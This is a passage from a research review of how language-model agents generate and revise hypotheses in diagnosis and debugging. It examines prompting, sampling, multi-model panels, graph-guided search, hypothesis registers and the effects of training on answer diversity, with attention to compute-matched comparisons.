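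The method compares separate runs, so it cannot show a single agent settling on an explanation or ignoring evidence. Mehta and Datta also did not test it on code. For debugging, an informative experiment would hold constant what the agent has read, as they suggest, and then add a log entry that contradicts its explanation. If the agent's hidden states then hardly changed and it kept its explanation, that would come much closer to showing a failure to revise. Researchers would still need to know the true cause of the software failure to tell whether the agent was wrong to keep its explanation or had good reason to doubt the log.

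## What makes a model consider more explanations?

An agent that settles too early on one cause might do better if it listed more causes first. Researchers have tried to encourage this by changing the prompt, the sampling method, the scaffold, or the model's training. Most of these methods also make the model write more, and extra attempts help by themselves. If a model names the shared-disk backup in 10% of its attempts, five independent attempts will include it 41% of the time. A panel of five roles that named the backup only 35% of the time would therefore do worse than repetition. Researchers seldom compare a method with the same model using the same amount of computation, which they need to do to show that the method works.

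### Asking for several causes at once

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked models for five answers in one reply, each with a probability. One version of the prompt allows only answers with a probability below 10%, which steers the model away from the answers it would usually give. An engineer could use this version to get explanations for the noon slowdown other than traffic and the database report.

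The comparison was close to fair because every method produced the same number of answers. For example, a model wrote 30 jokes on a topic, either one at a time or in six lists of five. People then rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The average was 1.83 for jokes written one at a time, 2.93 for plain lists, and 3.01 for lists with probabilities, so nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. For stories, plain lists hardly raised the average (from 2.74 to 2.76), but lists with probabilities raised it to 3.06.

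The test closest to proposing hypotheses used 40 questions with at least 20 right answers each, such as naming a US state. Across 100 answers, asking for a list with probabilities covered more of the right answers than asking for a plain list or a single answer, and almost none of the answers were wrong.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities did not consistently improve coverage. On a set of simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers when given an ordinary request to list 100. Coverage fell to 87.2% when the same request also asked for probabilities, and to 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, adding probabilities raised coverage slightly, from 92.4% to 93.8%.

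Neither result shows that a list helps a model find a true cause. Every US state is a correct answer, and the model can name them all, so the test mainly measures whether the model repeats itself. The probabilities may also not be the kind an investigator needs. Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities for the states closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. The engineer needs to know how likely a backup is given the graph, which may have little to do with how often people write about backups.

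Two other prompts target wrong explanations more directly. The first asks for arguments against the leading explanation, and the second asks what else could be true if every listed cause were wrong. An argument against lunchtime traffic, such as the slowdown on Sundays, makes that cause less likely, but the model may then switch to the database report, which is already on the list. The second prompt requires the model to propose a new explanation.

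Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much either prompt helps a model find a true cause with the same amount of compute. The natural control would be a plain request for three more causes, because any longer list might help. Researchers would also need to try both prompts on lists that already contain the true cause, since a model told to suppose its list is wrong may drop a correct answer.

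### Sampling more widely

Another approach is to ask the same question many times and make the answers vary more by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one.

Raising the temperature does little to make a model consider a very unlikely hypothesis. Suppose the model's choice of cause depends on one token, with a 99% chance of "database" and a 1% chance of "backup". At a temperature of 1.2, the chance of "backup" rises to about 2.1%. Twenty independent attempts would still all miss it 65% of the time, compared with 82% at a temperature of 1. A much higher temperature would help more, but it would also introduce errors into the rest of the reasoning.

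*Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a way to limit these errors. The model writes a plan in one call at a temperature of 1.2, then carries it out in a second call at the default temperature. In a diagnosis, the first call could name a possible cause and the second could work out whether it explains the symptoms. Because each answer takes two calls, the method would have to do better than the larger number of ordinary answers that the same compute could produce.

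Asking a model for a list of explanations may work better than sampling it repeatedly, because models are poor at producing random draws. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites research in which models trained to follow instructions kept giving the same answer when asked for a random draw, even though they could correctly describe the whole distribution in a single reply. A model that names the database as the cause in every run might still include the backup when asked for ten possible causes.

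### Panels of doctors and panels of models

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a scaffold in which one model plays five doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. The system then asked questions and ordered tests, and another model with access to the case file supplied the results.

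One role keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding. A second chooses the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third, the challenger, looks for evidence against the leading disease and proposes tests that could refute it. The other two keep costs down and check that the panel's requests are valid. After debating, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis.

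The panel diagnosed 81.9% of cases correctly with OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, compared with 78.6% for o3 alone. The difference, about ten cases, was not statistically significant. The panel reduced the average cost of medical care from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Running several panels and having a final one choose among their diagnoses raised accuracy to 85.5%, a statistically significant gain. Weaker models generally gained more from the panel than o3 did.

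These comparisons count the cost of medical tests but not the extra computation. Nori and colleagues consider computation negligible at about $0.15 a case, which makes sense for a hospital. But a single run of o3 is a weak control for several panels working in parallel, because several ordinary runs of o3, with another run to choose among their diagnoses, might have done as well. When o3 ran alone, its prompt was also short and didn't suggest keeping a list or looking for contrary evidence.

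One case shows how the panel can add a hypothesis. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 produced the hypothesis that antibiotics were poisoning the patient, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In the panel's first round, the role that keeps the list raised the possibility of a toxin from inside the hospital. When questioned about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and the final cost was $795.

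Nori and colleagues found this example by reading cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed. They report that the panel often looked for contrary evidence and changed course, but they did not count how often it succeeded because it had thought of another disease. They did not test the panel without its challenger, so the effect of that role is unknown.

In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) used panels of different models instead of different roles. Four models each read a description of an eye patient and named the most likely disease and four alternatives. Each model then ranked the four models' answers without knowing which model had written each one, and a chair model combined the answers and reviews into a final answer.

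Three of these councils diagnosed 100 cases and were right in 95%, 96% and 91% of them, while their members averaged 90.8%, 86.5% and 83.2%, respectively. A council uses nine model calls (four answers, four reviews and a synthesis) and each member's score comes from one, so this comparison doesn't equalize the number of calls either.

The published rankings suggest that most of the councils' seven-point gain came from ranking the right disease higher when a typical member had already listed it. Individual models put the right disease first in about 87% of their answers and among the five diseases they listed in about 95%. The councils put it first in 94% and second in another 2%, and almost never lower. The share of answers that left out the right disease therefore fell only from about 5% to just under 4%.

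A council can also lose good candidates. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro both gave more complete lists of possible diseases than the councils they belonged to. Councils gave fewer harmful answers overall, but they reduced harm from omissions alone less than other kinds of harm. Omissions alone caused harm in about 10% of councils' answers and 14% of individual models' answers. They made up 60% of the councils' harmful answers, compared with 45% for individual models. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that seeking consensus may discard findings on which the models don't agree.

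### Following the connections

A panel can discuss only the causes its members think of. In a computer system, a map of which components depend on which can supply more causes to consider. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes EoG, an agent built around such a map.

EoG starts with the components that have raised alerts. A language model looks at the data for one component and either labels it as the origin of the failure, a symptom, or healthy, or postpones the decision. It also names other components that may be responsible. An ordinary program records the labels, adds the newly named components to a queue, and chooses which component the model examines next. If a label changes, the program sends messages to the neighbouring components, and the model examines those components again.

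In Jha and colleagues' example, a database runs out of memory during a flash sale. The model first, reasonably, labels the database as the origin. On a second pass with traffic figures, which show the database receiving 30% more requests than usual, the model relabels it as a symptom. The messages then lead back through two other services to the frontend, where the extra traffic came from. Restarting the database would have helped only until its memory filled up again.

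Jha and colleagues ran EoG three times on each of 35 cloud failures. They compared it with an ordinary agent that reasons and uses tools in a loop, and that had the same tools and more. The table shows how often each model found the true origin of the failure in at least two of three runs, and the average amount of input it read per run.

| Model | Ordinary loop (%) | EoG without messages (%) | Full EoG (%) | Input tokens, ordinary loop | Input tokens, full EoG |
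|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4 | 82.9 | 88.6 | 779,000 | 1,837,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.7 | 74.3 | 88.6 | 230,000 | 1,751,000 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6 | 77.1 | 88.6 | 1,021,000 | 2,641,000 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 5,376,000 | 3,390,000 |

For the first three models, most of the gain came from following the connections, which adds candidates, rather than from the messages, which revise earlier labels. But these models read more than twice as much with EoG, so part of their improvement may come from seeing more data. Gemini 3 Flash is the most useful comparison because it improved by 20 points while reading about a third less. Even this comparison is incomplete, because the counts exclude reasoning tokens.

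The program that manages the search appears essential. With the same procedure in an ordinary agent's prompt, GPT-5.1 found the origin of 40% of failures in at least one of three runs, but of only 2.9% in at least two. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 74.3% and zero.

Jha and colleagues also changed the order in which an ordinary agent examined components, so that the agent worked from the symptom towards the cause, without adding any information. This raised the rate at which models found the origin in most of their runs by 14% to 70%, which is fairly good evidence that ordinary agents are sensitive to the order of the evidence.

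A map adds only the hypotheses that its connections lead to. EoG would consider the noon backup if the map showed which programs share a disk. It can also add a connection it finds in the logs, but if the disk appears in neither the map nor the logs, EoG still won't consider the backup.

*Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition* (Samir and Rahman, 2026) applies a similar idea to program code. Its system, CogniGent, uses a text search to find about 100 pieces of code that might be relevant to a bug report, and a small model narrows them down to about ten. For each piece, a larger model then writes one hypothesis about how it could have caused the bug. Other agents test the more promising hypotheses by following calls from one function to the next, and a final agent judges the evidence.

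In one bug, the database program HBase failed to delete a temporary copy of a table after restoring it. The code contained a command to delete the copy, but the program reported an error after the successful restoration and left the function before reaching that command. The text search ranked the faulty function 87th, and CogniGent ranked it first.

Across 591 bugs, CogniGent ranked a faulty function first in 22.7% of cases, compared with 12.2% for the text search. It ranked one in the top ten in 28.9%, compared with 24.6%, which is a smaller gain. CogniGent therefore did more to choose among the search's best candidates than to add new ones. Its hypotheses also differ mainly in location, because it forms only one hypothesis for each piece of code, even when that code could fail in two ways.

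Removing the step that writes hypotheses lowered the average precision of the rankings from 0.226 to 0.195, and removing the step that tests them lowered it to 0.183. Both steps seem useful, but the drops may partly reflect the reduced computation, because Samir and Rahman did not use the computation they saved for something else, such as a second ranking of the same code.

### Recording beliefs and revising them

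Other scaffolds focus on what happens to a hypothesis after the agent proposes it. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, gave an agent a register called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent enters each hypothesis with a probability, which it can change only by attaching evidence. It can mark a hypothesis as supported once the probability reaches 80%, or refuted once it falls to 20%. It can also refine or merge hypotheses.

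The agent can record new explanations in the register, but the model still has to think of them. On a question about why certain compounds prefer certain crystal structures, GPT-5.5 entered an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run and GPT-4.1 entered 4.0. Many of GPT-5.5's later entries were refinements or combinations of earlier ones.

Takahara and Mizoguchi compared the agent with one that made and revised plans but had no register. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating a belief. This result partly reflects the design of the comparison, because only the agent with the register had a tool for updating beliefs. They ran each agent three times and compared the agents' behaviour, not the accuracy of their conclusions.

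The agent also chooses its own probabilities and certifies its own evidence. Merged hypotheses began with an average probability of 81%, already above the threshold for support, and every hypothesis that started above 70% ended as supported. As Takahara and Mizoguchi point out, either these hypotheses were good or the agent did not test them hard enough. The register makes it easier for a person to see when the agent fails to revise a hypothesis, but there is no evidence yet that it makes this failure less common.

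*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures whether revision leads to better explanations. Its agent keeps several rival causal models. It chooses an experiment on which the models disagree, records their predictions, runs it, and then revises the models that were wrong. A revision can change a coefficient or introduce new structure by adding a connection or a hidden variable. Before accepting a revision, the agent checks it against all the earlier experiments.

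The researchers used DiscoverPhysics, the set of simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws. The table shows how well GPT-5.5 explained those laws with different versions of the method.

| Version | Explanation score (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 51.6 |
| EvoSCM with one causal model | 63.3 |
| EvoSCM with four | 74.9 |
| EvoSCM with six (the standard version) | 75.1 |
| EvoSCM with eight | 75.0 |
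| Standard version, but with random experiments | 47.5 |
| Standard version, but with hypotheses written as ordinary text | 48.2 |

Increasing the number of causal models from one to four raised the score by 11.6 points, and adding more did not raise it further. When the agent chose experiments at random, it did slightly worse than the ordinary agent. The extra hypotheses therefore seem to have helped only when the agent used the differences between them to decide what to test.

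All the methods had the same limit on experiments, and EvoSCM used fewer than the ordinary agent. It probably used more computation per experiment, because it maintains and revises six models. The comparison is fair if the number of experiments is the main constraint, but it doesn't show what an ordinary agent could do with as many tokens as EvoSCM.

EvoSCM passed 56.4% of single attempts, compared with 7.3% for the ordinary agent. The ordinary agent's score is surprisingly low, since Wiemann and colleagues had measured 21.7% for the same model. The set-ups may differ, since EvoSCM was still revising its law in round 59 in one world, whereas the original test allowed at most 16 rounds.

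Even so, these results count against Ríos-García and colleagues' conclusion that scaffolds hardly matter, because neither scaffold they compared made the agent keep rival explanations or search a map.

Zhao and colleagues also gave the causal models developed by GPT-5.6 Sol to Qwen 3.6, a weaker model that had failed every world by itself. Qwen then passed 39.9% of single attempts, so it could use laws it had not been able to find. Because the causal models contained equations and coefficients as well as the basic idea, we can't tell whether naming the idea would have been enough.

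### How training narrows the range

A language model first learns to predict a large body of text. Developers then train it further on people's preferences and on problems whose answers a program can check. Both kinds of further training can make unusual explanations rarer.

Zhang and colleagues argue that preference training has this effect because people like familiar text. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness, and found that people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. If a model learns this preference, its probabilities for equally good answers become

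trained probability ∝ (original probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

Here α is the strength of the preference for typical text, and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favours answers that were already common.

For instance, a model might originally name the database as the cause 60% of the time, traffic 30% and the backup 10%. With γ = 2, these rates become about 78%, 20% and 2%. The chance that twenty independent attempts never name the backup rises from 12% to 64%.

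Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems written by a 70-billion-parameter model at successive stages of training. The model scored 45.4% after its initial training. With ordinary requests, its score fell to 20.8% after training on example answers and to 10.8% after preference training. When asked for lists of poems with probabilities, it still scored around 30%, so it had kept some variety that ordinary requests no longer produced.

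Training on problems with checkable answers can narrow the range of explanations a model proposes for a different reason. For example, the database might cause 90% of the noon slowdowns in a set of training cases and a backup the other 10%, with the same evidence in both. If each answer earns a point for naming the true cause, the best strategy is to blame the database every time. The model would earn 90% of the points and never propose a backup.

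If a group of eight independent answers earned a point whenever at least one was right, the best strategy would be to name the backup in about 42% of answers. The group would then include the true cause 99.8% of the time. A model trained to give the best single answer may therefore not be a good source of eight different hypotheses.

Rare hypotheses also have few chances to earn a reward, because training can reinforce an explanation only when the model produces it. If a model proposes an explanation in 1% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts will leave it out about 92% of the time.

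### Does reinforcement learning add new solutions?

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more probable, but researchers disagree about whether it can also help a model find solutions it could not reach before. They usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. The paper concluded that training had made solutions the original models could already produce easier to sample, without adding new ones.

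For example, suppose the original model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt, while the trained model always solves six and never solves the other four. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60% of the problems and the original model solves 10% on average. With 50 attempts per problem, the original model solves 99.5% on average, while the trained model still solves 60%.

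Two replies from 2025 dispute the conclusion. In *ProRL*, researchers at Nvidia trained a model for longer and on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original had failed in every attempt. Wen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected to the measure because a model given enough attempts can reach a right answer through wrong reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained model kept its advantage at large values of k.

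Part of the disagreement is about what "could not reach" means. A model with a one in 10,000 chance of finding a solution will fail 1,000 attempts in a row about 90% of the time. Training that raises this chance to 50% adds no new solution in the strict sense, but it does in practice for an engineer who can make only ten attempts. Recent mathematical discoveries by AI don't settle the dispute, because they don't show which stage of training made them possible.

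Some researchers reward variety directly. *Sample What You Say* describes several methods, including its own, in which the reward for one answer depends on the others in its group. A simple version would divide one point among the answers that give the same correct explanation. If seven answers gave one correct explanation and an eighth gave a different correct one, each of the seven would earn a seventh of a point and the eighth would earn a full point. This works only if the checker accepts more than one explanation.

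He and colleagues also used their GEAR measures to train models. They started with the goals that models learned quickly and later put more weight on harder ones, such as proposing hypotheses that make different predictions. The models improved on all of GEAR's measures without seeing reference answers. They also improved on other tests of abduction, which matters more because a model can make its predictions more varied without finding more true explanations. Unlike a panel, a model trained this way doesn't need extra calls each time someone uses it.

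### What a longer list costs

A longer list is more likely to include the true cause, but it also makes the choice harder. The chance of a correct answer is the chance that the list includes the true cause, multiplied by the chance that the model chooses it when it is listed. If a list of five causes includes the true one in 70% of cases and the model chooses it in 80% of those, the model is right 56% of the time. A list of ten that includes the true cause in 78% of cases does better only if the model chooses it in more than about 72% of those cases.

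More candidates can also mean more false leads. Suppose an engineer runs a separate test for every cause on the list, and each test of a wrong cause has a 5% chance of implicating it. The chance of at least one false lead is 19% with four wrong causes on the list and 62% with 19.

There is little direct evidence on how long a list can get before it reduces a model's final accuracy. In EvoSCM, going from four causal models to eight neither helped nor noticeably hurt. Zhang and colleagues found that answer quality dropped when they asked for too many answers in one reply, but they were not measuring diagnoses.

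Considering more hypotheses does not always require more tests. Among unaided models in Nori and colleagues' study, those that spent more on tests were generally more accurate. But the panel spent less than o3 alone and was at least as accurate, probably because it chose tests that distinguished between diseases and asked the patient questions before ordering expensive tests.

Sometimes it is better to spend the effort on gathering evidence. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) introduces FORECAST, a tool that runs a program's passing and failing tests and records where the runs differ. One example is a function that should return the middle of three numbers but sometimes returns the wrong one. Both passing and failing tests reach the faulty line, so naming the line does not explain the failure. FORECAST would report that one input,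 y, was smaller than another, x, when the failing test reached that line. It adds a short sequence of such differences to the bug report before the repair agent starts.

Five agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 48.5% of 300 bugs without the sequence of differences for each bug and 70.9% with it. With the sequence, they also used 60% fewer tokens per fixed bug. Giving them the sequence from a different bug had almost no effect, so the gain did not come from a longer prompt. Putting the differences in random order, or giving only their locations, removed most of the gain.

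FORECAST needs a test that reproduces the failure. The benchmark supplied one, but an engineer may not have one. It also takes a median of 40 minutes of machine time per bug. A fix counted as successful if it passed the benchmark's tests, so some successful agents may still have had the wrong explanation. A recorded difference can both suggest a cause and provide evidence for it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents had previously failed to think of the right explanation or had lacked the evidence to choose it.
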